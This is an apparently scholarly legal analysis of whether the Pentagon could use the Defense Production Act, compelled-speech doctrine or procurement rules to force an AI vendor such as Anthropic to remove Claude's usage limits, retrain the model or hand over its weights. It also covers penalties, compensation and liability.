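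Commentators disagree about how far the doctrine should apply to security measures. Meyer and Sitaraman (2023), in *The National Security Consequences of the Major Questions Doctrine*, warned that the doctrine threatened the very broad laws presidents use for economic sanctions and other economic warfare. *Major Questions Doctrine, Foreign Affairs, and the New Economic Statecraft* (2026), a note in the Harvard Law Review, argues that courts should apply the doctrine to economic measures that presidents justify by national security. It observes that administrations present such measures to the public as industrial policy, then ask courts for the deference owed in foreign affairs.

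Seven months before Hegseth's threat, Ward wrote that the DPA uses "precisely the type of broad language" that the Court had recently found unclear, and urged Congress to make it more specific before a crisis. Ward mainly worried that large defense contractors would sue and delay a mobilization against China. But if a Pentagon official thought an order to build certain weapons first could be challenged under the doctrine, an order to redesign a commercial product looks at least as vulnerable.

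Even so, a vendor could not count on five justices to apply the doctrine to a defense order. Only three relied on it in ruling against the tariffs, and some of them might apply it less strictly in a military case. The vendor would probably need votes from Kagan, Sotomayor or Jackson, who decided the tariff case without it, so it would do better to argue first from the ordinary meaning of "allocate" and the stated purpose of the acceptance power, and use the doctrine as support.

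### Handing over the weights

An order for the weights of a current model would not require the vendor to create anything. Anthropic already hands over copies of its models for the Pentagon and its contractors to run. But permission to run a model is much narrower than a right to copy, study and retrain it. A vendor that sells only access could argue that it does not supply unrestricted possession of the weights. Meta could not argue this about Llama-3.3-70B, because anyone can download its weights. For the same reason, the government would have little need for an order to get them.

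The weights, like any copy of a model, might count as "materials" under the Act. The part of the definition that covers technical information would not help the government, because the weights are the model itself, not an aid to using it.

The vendor's stronger argument is that the government would be requisitioning the company's property. An order to supply makes a company sell the kind of thing it sells to other customers, while a requisition takes property the government needs, whether or not the owner normally sells it. Congress separated the two powers in 1950, putting priorities and allocations in Title I of the DPA and the requisition power, which lapsed in 1953, in Title II.

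The tariff decision strengthens this argument, and here the vendor could rely on the binding part of the opinion. Six justices reasoned that when Congress deals with both regulating and taxing, it does so separately and expressly, so a power to regulate does not normally include a power to tax. The same reasoning suggests that a power to order supplies does not include a power to requisition property. If the president could use Title I orders to take whatever he needed, Congress would have had little reason to write Title II.

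The government could argue that taking a copy of the weights is not a seizure. Truman took control of the steel mills away from their owners, whereas Anthropic would keep its own weights and could go on selling access to Claude. A court might well accept this argument if the government were allowed only to run the copy, since that is close to what Anthropic already provides. The argument would be less convincing for an unrestricted copy, because much of the weights' value depends on competitors not having them, and the government could use its copy to replace Anthropic's services. Even if the government paid for the copy, it would still need legal authority to compel the sale.

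An order for the weights might still appeal to the Pentagon, because its own researchers or another contractor could then do the retraining. Anthropic could no longer complain about having to design a product it objected to. But the people doing the work would not have trained the original model, and they might not have Anthropic's training data or tests. If removing a restriction also changed the model's other behavior, they would have to find those changes themselves, possibly after the military had started using the model.

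## Whether a compelled change to a model is compelled speech

Even if the DPA authorized an order to retrain a model, the vendor could argue that the order violated the First Amendment, which limits what Congress itself may authorize. The amendment stops the government from silencing people. Since the 1940s, courts have held that it also stops the government from making people say things they do not believe. Applied to an order to retrain Claude, the argument would run roughly as follows:

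1. A developer expresses its values when it chooses what its model will refuse to do.
2. An order to retrain the model would make the developer express values it rejects.
3. The government's interest in national defense does not justify this.
4. The order is therefore unconstitutional.

No court has ruled on whether a compelled change to a model is compelled speech, and Rozenshtein considers the question unsettled. The compelled-speech argument is strong against some orders the government could write, but weak against the one Hegseth most likely had in mind.

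### A different claim from the one Anthropic brought

Anthropic's lawsuits accused the government of retaliation. To win such a claim, a company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government took serious action against it, and that the speech caused the action. In a compelled-speech case, the company would object to what the order made it do, and the officials' motives would matter much less. Anthropic could bring such a case even if the official who issued the order knew nothing about its views on AI safety.

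The two courts that ruled in 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California and the appeals court in Washington, both treated Anthropic's advocacy as the protected speech but disagreed about whether it caused the company's exclusion. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes the appeals court's view that "the nub of this dispute was contractual". Neither ruling settles whether the design of a model is speech.

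Some of Anthropic's supporters wanted a broader ruling. In a June brief to Judge Lin, FIRE (2026), a free-speech group, joined the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Cato Institute and two other organizations in arguing that the government had violated the First Amendment both by punishing Anthropic for speaking and by demanding changes to Claude's safeguards, which the groups considered expressive choices. They compared forcing a developer to run a model without technical safeguards to telling a newspaper which articles to print. Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on retaliation, so she did not need to rely on this comparison.

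### Whether training a model is expression

The case for the first premise starts with how Anthropic trains Claude. Its staff wrote a "constitution", a long document setting out the values they want the model to have. Anthropic uses the constitution to produce training examples and rank possible answers.

Özden (2026), in *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn’t Make*, identifies expression at three points: when staff write Claude's constitution, when they train the model on it, and when the model answers users. Özden, then a law student at Cornell, would rely only on the first two. This avoids the difficult question of whether Claude's answers are Anthropic's own speech, which also affects who is liable for defamation. Training involves many human judgments, such as whether the model refuses too often and when to stop training. Özden regards the weights as the finished work, much as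 a website is the finished work of its designer.

Two Supreme Court decisions support the view that selecting and arranging other people's speech can be expression. In *Hurley* (1995), the Court held that Massachusetts could not make the organizers of a Boston parade include a group whose message they did not want to convey. Choosing who marched was expression even though the organizers had not written the other marchers' banners and the parade had no single theme. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Court considered Texas and Florida laws that restricted how social media companies moderate posts. It sent both cases back to the lower courts, but a majority said that a platform expresses itself when it compiles a feed according to its own standards.

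*Moody* also helps the government. The majority did not decide whether a feed is expressive if its algorithm responds only to what users do online. Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a human being has made an expressive choice if a company tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and the tool works out what that means. Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch, pointed out that even the people who build such systems often do not understand the systems' decisions. In August 2026 a California judge refused to block a state law on personalized feeds for minors. The judge considered the feeds a "mirror" of users' own interests, not free speech (Stanciuc, 2026, *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*).

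Anthropic's staff chose the values behind Claude's refusals, and the model may refuse exactly what the user wants, so the refusals are not much like a mirror. Alito's point is harder to answer, because retraining can change a model in ways its developer did not intend, so some of what the weights contain is not a message from anyone.

Courts have also been cautious about model outputs. The leading case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, brought by a mother who alleged that a chatbot caused her 14-year-old son's death. In May 2025, federal trial judge Anne Conway allowed the company to assert its users' right to receive the chatbot's words. But she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the words were speech, according to AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), which criticizes the ruling. *The Listener's First Amendment* explains that Conway let design-defect claims proceed by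 treating the chatbot as a product for that purpose, without holding that it was one. The parties settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her decision. *Garcia* therefore leaves open whether chatbot output is speech, and it has little bearing on training.

Whether a restriction counts as speech could also depend on the vendor's reason for it. An elevator's weight limit reflects its maker's judgment, but few people would call it a message. Amodei's main objection to autonomous weapons was a similar judgment, that Claude was not reliable enough to run them. His objection to mass surveillance was more clearly about political values. A refusal to help with surveillance would therefore be easier to defend as expression than a refusal to run a weapon, although Anthropic told the court that giving up either limit would contradict its "deeply held values".

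The argument can make it harder for vendors to sell to the military. Judge Gregory Katsas's opinion for the appeals court (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that training gives Claude an "identity, character, values, and personality". That is good evidence that training is expressive. But the majority cited Anthropic's practice of building its restrictions into Claude as a reason the Pentagon could consider the model a risk. A company that insists its model carries its values makes it easier for a customer with different values to say that it cannot depend on the model.

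### Whether the order would make the developer speak

If training is expression, the second premise has good support. In *Barnette* (1943), the Supreme Court held that West Virginia could not make schoolchildren salute the flag. In *Wooley* (1977), it held that New Hampshire could not punish a driver for covering the state motto, "Live Free or Die", on his license plate. The state was using his car to display an idea he rejected, even though few people would have thought the words were his.

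The closest precedent to retraining is *303 Creative* (2023), because it involved making something new. The Court held, six to three, that Colorado could not use its anti-discrimination law to make a designer create wedding websites for same-sex couples. Özden argues that making Anthropic write a new constitution and train a model on it would be the same kind of compulsion. However, the Pentagon would certainly not agree that Claude is expressive, and the justices in *303 Creative* did not have to decide what makes a product expressive because Colorado had already agreed that the websites would be.

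The government would probably rely most on *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006). Congress had threatened universities with the loss of federal funds if their law schools did not give military recruiters the same access to students as other employers. The law schools objected to the military's exclusion of openly gay people and argued that helping the recruiters would send a message they rejected. The Court ruled against them without dissent. It held that the law regulated the schools' conduct rather than their speech and left them free to criticize the policy. The schools had to send some emails and post notices for the recruiters, but the Court treated this speech as incidental to the conduct.

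The Pentagon could say that it wanted Claude to do certain work and did not care what Anthropic thought of the work. Anthropic could publish its objections the same day. The comparison with the law schools fits a change to a usage policy fairly well, but it fits retraining less well. The law schools did not have to change what they taught, whereas Anthropic's staff would have to decide what the new model should value and then teach it those values.

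Michael Dorf, a law professor, makes a related objection in *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (Dorf on Law, 2026). He imagines a company that sells humane traps to the National Park Service on the condition that it uses them only to relocate wild animals. The service then asks to use the traps for any lawful purpose, and the company refuses because it suspects the service wants to kill wolves to benefit ranchers. In Dorf's view, the refusal is conduct, not speech, even if the company acts on principle and explains its principles in public. He allows that a language model may differ from a trap because it is in a sense built out of expression, and he leaves open whether *303 Creative* would help Anthropic.

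Özden answers that the Pentagon was asking for more than different terms, because Anthropic could have satisfied it only by rewriting Claude's constitution. The court record does not support this very well, because the negotiations were about contract language. Claude Gov may have refused some of the disputed tasks, as Özden infers from Anthropic's descriptions of it. If so, the Pentagon might have needed the model retrained later, but Hegseth's deadline was for Anthropic to agree to a clause.

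### Whether national defense is a good enough reason

When the government compels speech, courts usually apply strict scrutiny, a test the government rarely passes. The government must show that it has a compelling interest and that it could not achieve its aim in a way that burdens speech less. National defense is a compelling interest, so the dispute would mostly be about the second requirement.

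In February 2026 the government had several alternatives to compelling the change, since it had other vendors and could also have trained a model whose weights are public. It would have a much stronger case if it could show that only one company's model would meet its needs and that nobody else could adapt a model in time.

FIRE and its allies cited *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) to argue that national security does not lower the standard. They are right about the standard, but the government won that case. The Court upheld a ban on giving foreign terrorist groups even expert advice on peaceful activities, and it deferred heavily to the government's judgment about the danger. In *FAIR*, the Court also stressed that Congress deserves great deference when it legislates to raise and support armies. A judge could therefore apply a strict test in name and still accept the Pentagon's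 account of what it needed.

The vendor might be able to avoid this contest. Özden notes that the Court in *303 Creative* did not say it was applying strict scrutiny and treated the bar on compelled speech more like an absolute rule. But Özden doubts the Court meant to abandon the usual test without saying so, which seems right, especially for a military case.

### Four orders, from a public chatbot to a contract clause

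The First Amendment argument would be strongest if the government ordered a company to train its public chatbot to praise the president. The order would dictate a political viewpoint, the public would read the answers, and many readers would take them for the company's own position. Users could also object. EFF warns that if chatbot answers had no protection, the government could ban chatbots that criticize the administration. Even a judge who doubted that a model can speak would probably see the order as an attempt to control public debate. It would also be hard to find authority for the order in the DPA.

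The compelled-speech argument is harder to make for a model that runs only inside a classified system. The Pentagon would be asking the questions and reading the answers, so nobody outside would mistake them for Anthropic's views. The answers might also count as the government's own speech. Özden accepts that an argument based only on outputs would probably fail here. The Pentagon could use the DPA to have Anthropic retrain Claude and hand over the weights, and Anthropic would then no longer run the model.

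An argument based on training would be stronger, because a novelist whom the government forced to write a book would have a complaint even if only one official read it. But its strength would depend on what the order required. If Anthropic's staff had to write new values for the model, their position would be much like the website designer's. If the Pentagon supplied the training examples and the staff only ran the computers, they would be closer to technicians. And if Anthropic only handed over its existing weights for someone else to retrain, it would not have to express anything new.

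If a model identifies targets, the government has a good argument that it is regulating what the model does rather than what it expresses. Such a model might take in drone video and return coordinates for a weapon to use. In a 2001 case about software that unlocked DVDs, a federal appeals court in New York held that computer code is speech, but that the government needs less justification to regulate what the code does. A court could treat a targeting model the same way.

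The government could strengthen its legal position by ordering a result and letting the company choose how to achieve it. Özden imagines a company whose bodyguard robots kill innocent people too readily. On Özden's theory, a law against training robots to kill would face strict scrutiny because it would regulate what the company teaches. A law that no robot may kill would be easier to defend, since the company could comply by adding a physical lock or a software filter. The Pentagon could order a system that finds certain vehicles with a stated accuracy and let Anthropic decide how to build it. If Anthropic could comply only by changing the model's values, Özden expects that courts would apply intermediate scrutiny, which a genuine military need would often satisfy.

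FIRE's brief also describes a system that monitors Americans' social media posts for criticism of the government and identifies anonymous authors. The brief treats removing a safeguard against such a system as forcing Anthropic into silence. But the example is alarming mainly because of what would happen to the critics, who would have their own constitutional claims whether or not a model's safeguards are speech.

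The compelled-speech argument is weakest against an order that changes contract terms but not the model, which is probably what Hegseth threatened. Anthropic would not have to write or train anything. FIRE and its allies point out that the usage policy reflects the company's values, but so do many contract terms, including the one on Dorf's animal traps, and the government regulates contracts all the time. If the order also made Anthropic declare publicly that Claude was safe for autonomous weapons, or forbade it to say otherwise, that requirement would be an ordinary First Amendment violation, whether or not the model itself is speech.

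An order to switch off real-time safeguards falls between these cases. A filter that blocks certain outputs is a lot like the content moderation in *Moody*, so a vendor could fairly call it an editorial choice. But the comparison with a public feed is not very convincing if the filter blocks only outputs that a single military customer has requested.

### What the government may demand of those it pays

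The Pentagon would be paying for whatever it ordered, so a court might also consider the unconstitutional conditions doctrine, which bars the government from using a benefit to make someone give up a constitutional right, even if that person isn't entitled to the benefit.

The most useful case is *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (*AOSI*), decided in 2013. Congress had funded organizations fighting HIV and AIDS abroad, on the condition that they adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. Some feared this would make it harder to work with prostitutes, who were among the people they most needed to reach. The Supreme Court struck down the condition, six to two. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the government may set conditions that define the program it funds, but may not use the money to control what recipients say outside the program.

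Under that distinction, the Pentagon can require a model it buys to answer lawful military questions, since this defines what it is buying. It could not make the contract depend on Anthropic endorsing autonomous weapons or ending its campaign for AI regulation. It probably also could not require the company to remove the same refusals from the chatbot it sells to the public. A vendor with only one model for all its customers would have a harder case to argue, because any change for the Pentagon would reach everyone else. Claude Gov shows that a developer can keep a military version separate, so a condition on that version can stay within the program.

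The Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation (2026) argued to the appeals court in Washington that the government had imposed unconstitutional conditions "outside relevant contracting". FIRE and its allies raised the unconstitutional conditions doctrine more briefly, as a reason to doubt that the Pentagon could end its contract with Anthropic over the company's speech.

Paying the company would not be enough for the government to defend a DPA order under *AOSI*. Roberts assumed in that case that an organization that dislikes a condition can normally turn down the money, and the acceptance power removes that choice. *FAIR* would help the government more, because the Court said that Congress could have required access for recruiters directly, without offering funds. But that reasoning helps only if the government may compel the retraining. The Pentagon might therefore be free to require a model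 without certain refusals in a voluntary contract, but still violate the First Amendment by ordering an unwilling company to train one.

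## What follows a threat or an order: refusal, penalties, payment and liability

A dispute over a vendor's usage limits would probably start with an informal warning, because a company can do little about a warning but can challenge a formal order in court. Suppose a vendor supplies the Pentagon with a model under a contract that prohibits using it in fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon wants the model for all lawful uses. An official tells the vendor's chief executive that the department will use the DPA if the company does not agree.

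### Pressure before any order

A vendor facing only a threat has no order to challenge in court yet, and it cannot be sure that it would win such a challenge. Its customers, investors and staff may also hear about the threat. Rozenshtein argued in February 2026 that Hegseth did not need to win in court if his threat was credible enough to change a company's behavior. He quoted Baker's observation that sometimes "the availability of potential authority is sufficient leverage" for the government to get what it wants through consultation.

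In 1950, the year the Defense Production Act passed, the commerce secretary told Congress that officials would try voluntary methods first and hold the compulsory powers in reserve as a "big stick". That testimony appears in Ainsworth's (1976) opinion in *Eastern Air Lines, Inc. v. McDonnell Douglas Corporation*, a federal appeals court's decision on informal pressure under the Act.

Eastern ordered 99 jets from Douglas Aircraft in the 1960s. Ninety arrived an average of 80 days late, and Eastern won a judgment of about $24.5 million. McDonnell Douglas, which had taken over Douglas's obligations, blamed the Vietnam War. Its suppliers had been putting military orders first, although commercial aircraft had the same DO rating as most military ones. The Pentagon had asked for the commercial rating to be removed, then dropped the request on the understanding that manufacturers would informally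 favor particular military orders. Officials told companies that they would get a formal directive if they resisted. An executive at Pratt & Whitney, Douglas's only engine supplier, testified that the company cooperated to protect the rating on its commercial orders.

The trial judge had told the jury that only formal ratings and directives could excuse the delays. Ainsworth disagreed and ordered a new trial. He found that nothing in the Act stopped the government from seeking priority informally, and held that McDonnell Douglas was not liable for any delay the informal policy caused. Like earlier courts, he looked at "the reality of coercion" rather than its form.

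This makes it safer for a company to give in to a threat, and so probably makes threats more effective. But the officials in that case could have compelled the same priority with a formal directive at any time, and Ainsworth relied on this when he called resistance futile. If the DPA does not authorize an order to delete a usage limit, officials have much less legal power to back an informal demand to delete one.

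Officials can also threaten to use a power they have to get something they could not order. In November 2026 the Washington Post reported that Hegseth and other Pentagon leaders had discussed using the DPA to pressure the board of Nvidia, the AI chipmaker. They reportedly wanted the board to bring back chief executive Jensen Huang, who had resigned on November 12 after admitting that he had been unfaithful to his wife. The Post cited three people familiar with the matter, according to Cook (2026), in *Pentagon denies Pete Hegseth floated wartime law to pressure Nvidia*. The Post also named Emil Michael, who had negotiated with Anthropic, as a participant. A Pentagon official told Newsweek that the discussions "never happened". Nvidia reinstated Huang on November 23.

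The Jerusalem Post's *Pete Hegseth, officials weighed using emergency law to reinstate Nvidia's Huang* points out that the Act does not let a president make personnel changes at a private company. But an unnamed administration official told the Washington Post that the Act could be used to force Nvidia to shift more production to military projects, which would reduce its profits. Accounts of the Washington Post report do not show that anyone made this threat to the board, so the episode is poor evidence that such threats work. It does suggest that the Pentagon might threaten to fill the invented vendor's servers with rated orders, which the Act fairly clearly allows if the defense need is real, and offer to hold off if the vendor drops its limit on weapons.

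Threats can fail too, as Hegseth's did when Anthropic refused.

### The formal order and the choice it forces

Suppose the hypothetical vendor also refuses, and the Pentagon places a DO-rated order for a year's access to the model for all lawful uses, starting in 40 days. On its face, the order is ordinary. *Defense Production Act Lapse* (Ramish, Prince and Amorosi, 2025) reports that federal agencies issued more than 2.5 million rated contracts and orders in fiscal years 2018 to 2024.

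The vendor rejects the order because it sells the service only on its regular terms, which the Pentagon will not meet. Commerce then directs it to accept anyway. The vendor can still ask Commerce for an exception. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), Commerce had 25 working days to answer the request, and the vendor could appeal a denial to an assistant secretary. The start date could easily arrive before the vendor had a final answer, and the order would still bind it in the meantime.

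The company would then have to comply under protest or refuse. Under section 4513, a person who willfully fails to do what a Title I order requires faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. A general sentencing law appears to raise the maximum fine for a company to at least $200,000. Either fine is small for a large AI developer. The prison term is the more serious threat because prosecutors could charge executives personally.

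Prosecutors would have to prove that the refusal was willful, which in criminal law usually means the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful. An executive who had legal advice that the order was invalid could argue that the refusal was an honest disagreement about the law. Few executives would want to risk a criminal trial on that argument, especially after Commerce had directed the company in writing to accept the order.

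The government would more likely ask a court to enforce the order. Under section 4556 of the U.S. Code, once the president shows that someone has violated the Act or is about to, an injunction or other order "shall be granted without bond". But in *Hecht Co. v. Bowles* (1944), the Supreme Court held that almost identical words in a wartime price control law left judges their usual discretion to decide whether an injunction was appropriate. The vendor could also argue that the order was invalid, so it had not violated the Act. If it lost and still refused to comply, the court could hold it in contempt and impose fines that grew every day, which would put far more pressure on the company than the penalties in section 4513.

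Rozenshtein reported Charlie Bullock's view that a company in Anthropic's position would most likely comply under protest and immediately seek a temporary restraining order, which courts can sometimes grant within days. The steel companies did something similar in 1952. Complying under protest avoids the criminal risk, but it suits a dispute over steel better than one over usage limits. If the Pentagon already has a copy of the model, it could start the disputed use as soon as the vendor accepts the new terms, and a later ruling could not undo a strike the model had already helped carry out. The vendor would therefore do better to sue as soon as Commerce directs it to accept, and ask for a ruling before the start date.

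### What a judge would decide, and how much deference the Pentagon would get

The vendor could sue in federal district court, probably in its home district, arguing that officials had exceeded their authority under the Act. To get a restraining order, it would have to show that it was likely to win, that it would otherwise suffer harm that money could not repair, and that the order would be fair to both sides and in the public interest.

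Courts would defer to the president more on some of these points than on others. The vendor would have little chance of persuading a judge that the Pentagon does not need the model for autonomous weapons, because section 101(a) lets the president decide what is necessary or appropriate. In *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), a case about closing military bases, the Supreme Court held that judges may not review how a president uses discretion that a statute gives him. But judges can decide whether the statute gives him the power at all, as the Court did in the tariff case.

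The Pentagon would get more deference when the judge weighed the harm to each side. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the Supreme Court lifted two restrictions that lower courts had placed on Navy sonar training to protect whales and other marine mammals, largely because senior officers had explained why the training mattered. An officer's declaration that troops will be less safe without the model could have a similar effect. The vendor's best answer would be that the Pentagon had managed under the existing terms until last month and could continue for a few more months.

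For this reason a judge might well seek an interim arrangement, such as keeping the model available with the limit in place until the court decides the case. Anthropic offered nearly the same thing in February 2026. The Pentagon could reasonably object that this gives the vendor what it wants for as long as the lawsuit lasts. Judge Lin took almost six months to reach final judgment on an exclusion that took effect in early March, so a one-year order could be half over before a court ruled on whether it was lawful, and appeals would add more time.

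If the vendor complied and then won its case, the limit would return and the Pentagon would have to stop the disputed use. If the vendor complied and lost, it would have to perform the rest of the order but would have committed no crime. A vendor that refused and lost could still be prosecuted.

### What an order can do if staff walk out

Mass resignations would embarrass the vendor but would not stop an order to allow all lawful uses, because complying would take little more than someone approving the new terms.

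Resignations would be a much greater obstacle to an order to retrain the model, because few people know how the vendor trains its models. The government could not make researchers stay, since the priority power excludes employment contracts and the Thirteenth Amendment prohibits forced labor. A company that had lost most of its training team could also argue that it was no longer "capable" of performing the order.

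However, the company could not just stop work. Under the eCFR, a company that cannot fully comply with an allocation order must tell Commerce immediately, explain how much it can do and why it cannot do the rest, and then do as much as it can until Commerce changes or cancels the order. Commerce might expect it to reassign people or hire replacements.

Executives would also have to be careful about what they told their staff. The 2020 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations prohibited anyone from soliciting, influencing or permitting another person to omit an act that the DPA requires, and from acting in concert with others to do so. A researcher who resigns on principle faces little legal risk, because the duty to perform the order belongs to the company, but a chief executive who encourages the whole team to resign faces much more. The risk for employees who stay but collectively refuse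 the work is somewhere in between, and the government might treat their refusal as concerted disobedience. Prosecuting them would be strange, and it would not get the model trained.

### The price, and when an order becomes a taking

The vendor would be paid, though perhaps not the price it asked for. The two sides are supposed to negotiate the price. The Act bans price controls, but it also bans the vendor from charging more than it does for comparable orders. When the Pentagon wants work to begin before they have agreed on a price, its standard contract clause lets the contracting officer set a reasonable one if the talks fail. The vendor can appeal but has to keep working.

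A comparable order would be difficult to find. The most obvious candidate is the vendor's existing Pentagon contract, but it prohibits the use the Pentagon now wants to buy. The vendor could argue that permission for more uses is worth a higher price, and the Pentagon could answer that the model costs the same to run however it is used. Both arguments are reasonable, but they have little to do with why the vendor objected.

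The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. A vendor ordered to sell a year's access at a fair price probably has little to claim, since it keeps its model and has already received roughly what a court would award. It would have a stronger claim if it were forced to hand over an unrestricted copy of its weights. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, and that the government may owe compensation if it discloses or uses them after promising confidentiality. The vendor could argue that the price of a license does not cover its loss, particularly if the government passes the copy to a competitor.

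But a takings claim would rarely stop an order, because courts generally will not block a taking if the owner can sue for compensation later. A vendor that objects to autonomous weapons would therefore receive more money without preventing that use of its model.

Customers whose work the vendor delays have less legal protection. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), a company had a contract to buy steel plate below the market price, but the government requisitioned the mill's entire output. The Supreme Court held that the government had frustrated the contract without taking it, so it owed the buyer nothing. The DPA will usually prevent such a customer from recovering damages from the supplier as well.

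### Who pays when the model does harm

Suppose the vendor fails to get a restraining order and the Pentagon puts the model in armed drones. Months later, a drone misidentifies a bus as a military vehicle and attacks it. Two American aid workers are among the dead, and their families sue the vendor for supplying a model it knew was too unreliable for the job.

The vendor would first rely on section 4557 of the U.S. Code, which protects companies from liability for damages or penalties for any act "resulting directly or indirectly from compliance" with a rule, regulation or order under the DPA. The protection holds even if a court later declares the order invalid, so a vendor that complies under protest and then wins its case keeps the protection. Ramish and colleagues note that it also remains in force when the rest of the Act lapses.

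Read literally, those words cover the families' claim, since the vendor permitted this use only because it had to. But the shield's usual purpose is narrower. Ramish and colleagues describe it as protection against breach-of-contract claims from commercial customers whose orders were displaced by a rated order. Ainsworth wrote that the shield protects companies that obey invalid orders, but otherwise only restates the common law rule excusing a party whose performance has become impossible. In the Agent Orange litigation, the government argued that the shield covered only claims by displaced customers, and the Supreme Court did not need to decide whether that was correct. The vendor therefore could not be sure that the shield covers deaths and injuries.

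Even if read broadly, the liability shield would not reimburse the vendor's legal costs or bring back customers who leave in protest, and a foreign court would not have to apply it. It also would not protect the vendor from claims over a fault unrelated to the order, such as a software error the vendor carelessly introduced. A vendor that gave in to a phone call would have to persuade a court that the call counted as an "order". *Eastern Air Lines* would support that argument if the call requested priority, but perhaps not if it requested a change to the terms of use.

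The vendor's second defense would come from *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988). David Boyle, a Marine helicopter copilot, drowned after a crash off Virginia because he could not get out. His father argued that the escape hatch was defective, since it opened outward and water pressure would hold it shut. The Supreme Court held, five to four, that a military contractor is not liable under state law for a design defect if it meets three conditions:

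1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the government about dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

The third condition would be easy to meet if the vendor had objected as openly as Amodei did, because a company that publicly calls its model too unreliable for autonomous weapons has clearly warned the Pentagon.

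The first condition is harder to meet. The Court gave the example of an official who orders stock helicopters by model number. If their hatches open outward, the government has made no real decision about hatches, and the defense does not apply. An order for the existing model without its usage limits looks a lot like an order for stock helicopters, because the vendor made every decision about how the model works and the Pentagon chose only its use. So the government's best argument for the order, that it is only asking for the same product, would weaken the vendor's defense if that product killed someone.

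If an order to retrain the model specified that it must stop refusing to select targets, the government would have approved that feature. But retraining can also change behavior that the order didn't mention. If the new model became less reliable at identifying vehicles, the vendor would have difficulty showing that the government had approved precise specifications for that.

For deaths in combat, the vendor may have a better defense than either of these. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. Some of the families sued the makers of the ship's Aegis air defense system, but a federal appeals court in San Francisco rejected their claims in *Koohi v. United States* (1992). It reasoned that people whom American forces attack in combat, even by mistake, cannot sue the companies that made the weapons. A court could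 apply the same reasoning to the bus.

That defense would not help with the other use that Anthropic refused. If a model wrongly flagged an American as a terrorist suspect and the person lost a job over it, no combat would be involved, so the vendor would have to rely on *Boyle* and section 4557, whose scope is uncertain.

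## What the government can require as a buyer

The government does not need the DPA if a vendor is willing to sell a model on the government's terms. It can announce those terms in advance and spend its money elsewhere if a vendor refuses them. Unlike a DPA order, a purchasing condition lets the vendor choose whether to sell, though it makes refusing expensive.

The Supreme Court described this freedom in *Perkins v. Lukens Steel* (1940). Steel companies had sued to stop Labor Secretary Frances Perkins from setting minimum wages for work on government contracts. The Court ruled against them because nobody has a right to sell to the government on their own terms. It wrote that the government, like a private business, may choose its suppliers and "fix the terms and conditions upon which it will make needed purchases".

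Anthropic did not contest this in 2026. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for the company but still described the Pentagon as "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice".

A court can still reject a purchasing condition. In *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich* (1996), the federal appeals court in Washington struck down an order by President Clinton against contracting with companies that permanently replaced striking workers. The court concluded that the government was regulating labor relations, not just acting as a customer, and that the order conflicted with federal labor law. An AI vendor might cite the case if the Pentagon demanded changes to the vendor's terms for private customers. But the vendor would have to find a statute that the demand conflicts with, and no federal law protects usage policies the way labor law protected those employers.

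### The vendor's license as the starting point

For ordinary commercial software, agencies start with the vendor's terms. Section 12.212 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for federal purchasing, has long required agencies to buy commercial software under the licenses vendors customarily offer the public, provided those licenses are consistent with federal law and meet the government's needs. The government then gets only the rights in the license. Section 227.7202 of the Pentagon's supplement to the regulation has traditionally contained nearly the same rule.

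The government began rewriting these rules in 2025. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs contracts that other agencies use to buy commercial products, has applied new text to commercial purchases since November 2025. The wording that governs a contract therefore depends partly on the contract's date.

An agency can reject a vendor's standard license under either of the rule's two exceptions. Some common license terms conflict with federal law, such as a promise by the customer to cover the vendor's losses from lawsuits. A term banning use in autonomous weapons would not conflict with federal law, because no federal law requires the Pentagon to buy software that it can use for every lawful purpose.

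The Pentagon would have to rely on the other exception and argue that the license does not meet its needs. This would be easy, since agencies have a lot of freedom to define what they need. But the exception does not give the Pentagon the rights that the license leaves out. Under the traditional text, an agency generally cannot require a vendor to give up rights in commercial software except by mutual agreement. The Pentagon's supplement directs officials to negotiate for any extra rights and list them in the contract. If the negotiations fail, the Pentagon can accept the license's limits or buy something else.

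Agencies can also avoid bargaining over each license. A class deviation, for example, lets an agency use contract terms that differ from the standard regulations for a category of purchases. The Pentagon can also use an "other transaction", an agreement for research and prototypes that is exempt from most purchasing rules. It used one for OpenAI's $200 million award in 2025.

Neither method binds a vendor that does not sign. The government's standard commercial contract also requires both parties' written agreement to change its terms, so an agency cannot add a clause to an existing contract on its own. But it can end the contract for its own convenience, and a vendor that depends on the work may agree to the clause to avoid that.

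### The Pentagon's any-lawful-use clause

Hegseth made the Pentagon's demand to Anthropic a general purchasing policy in a memorandum of January 9, 2026. In it, the Department of War (2026) committed to using models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Hegseth gave the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment 180 days, until July 8, to add standard "any lawful use" language to any department contract to buy AI services.

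The memorandum is an instruction to officials, so it does not itself change any vendor's rights. A vendor takes on the obligation only by signing a contract that contains the clause. The Pentagon can refuse to award a new contract to a vendor that won't accept the clause, but it would normally need the vendor's consent to add the clause to an existing contract.

The clause removes restrictions in the usage policy, but it does not require the model to do everything the customer asks. A vendor could sign it and deliver a model that still refuses some lawful requests because of its training. The memorandum does not mention real-time safeguards either. The Pentagon might treat frequent refusals as a failure to perform, especially if the contract describes the tasks the model must carry out, but it would be relying on that description rather than on the clause's permission to use the model.

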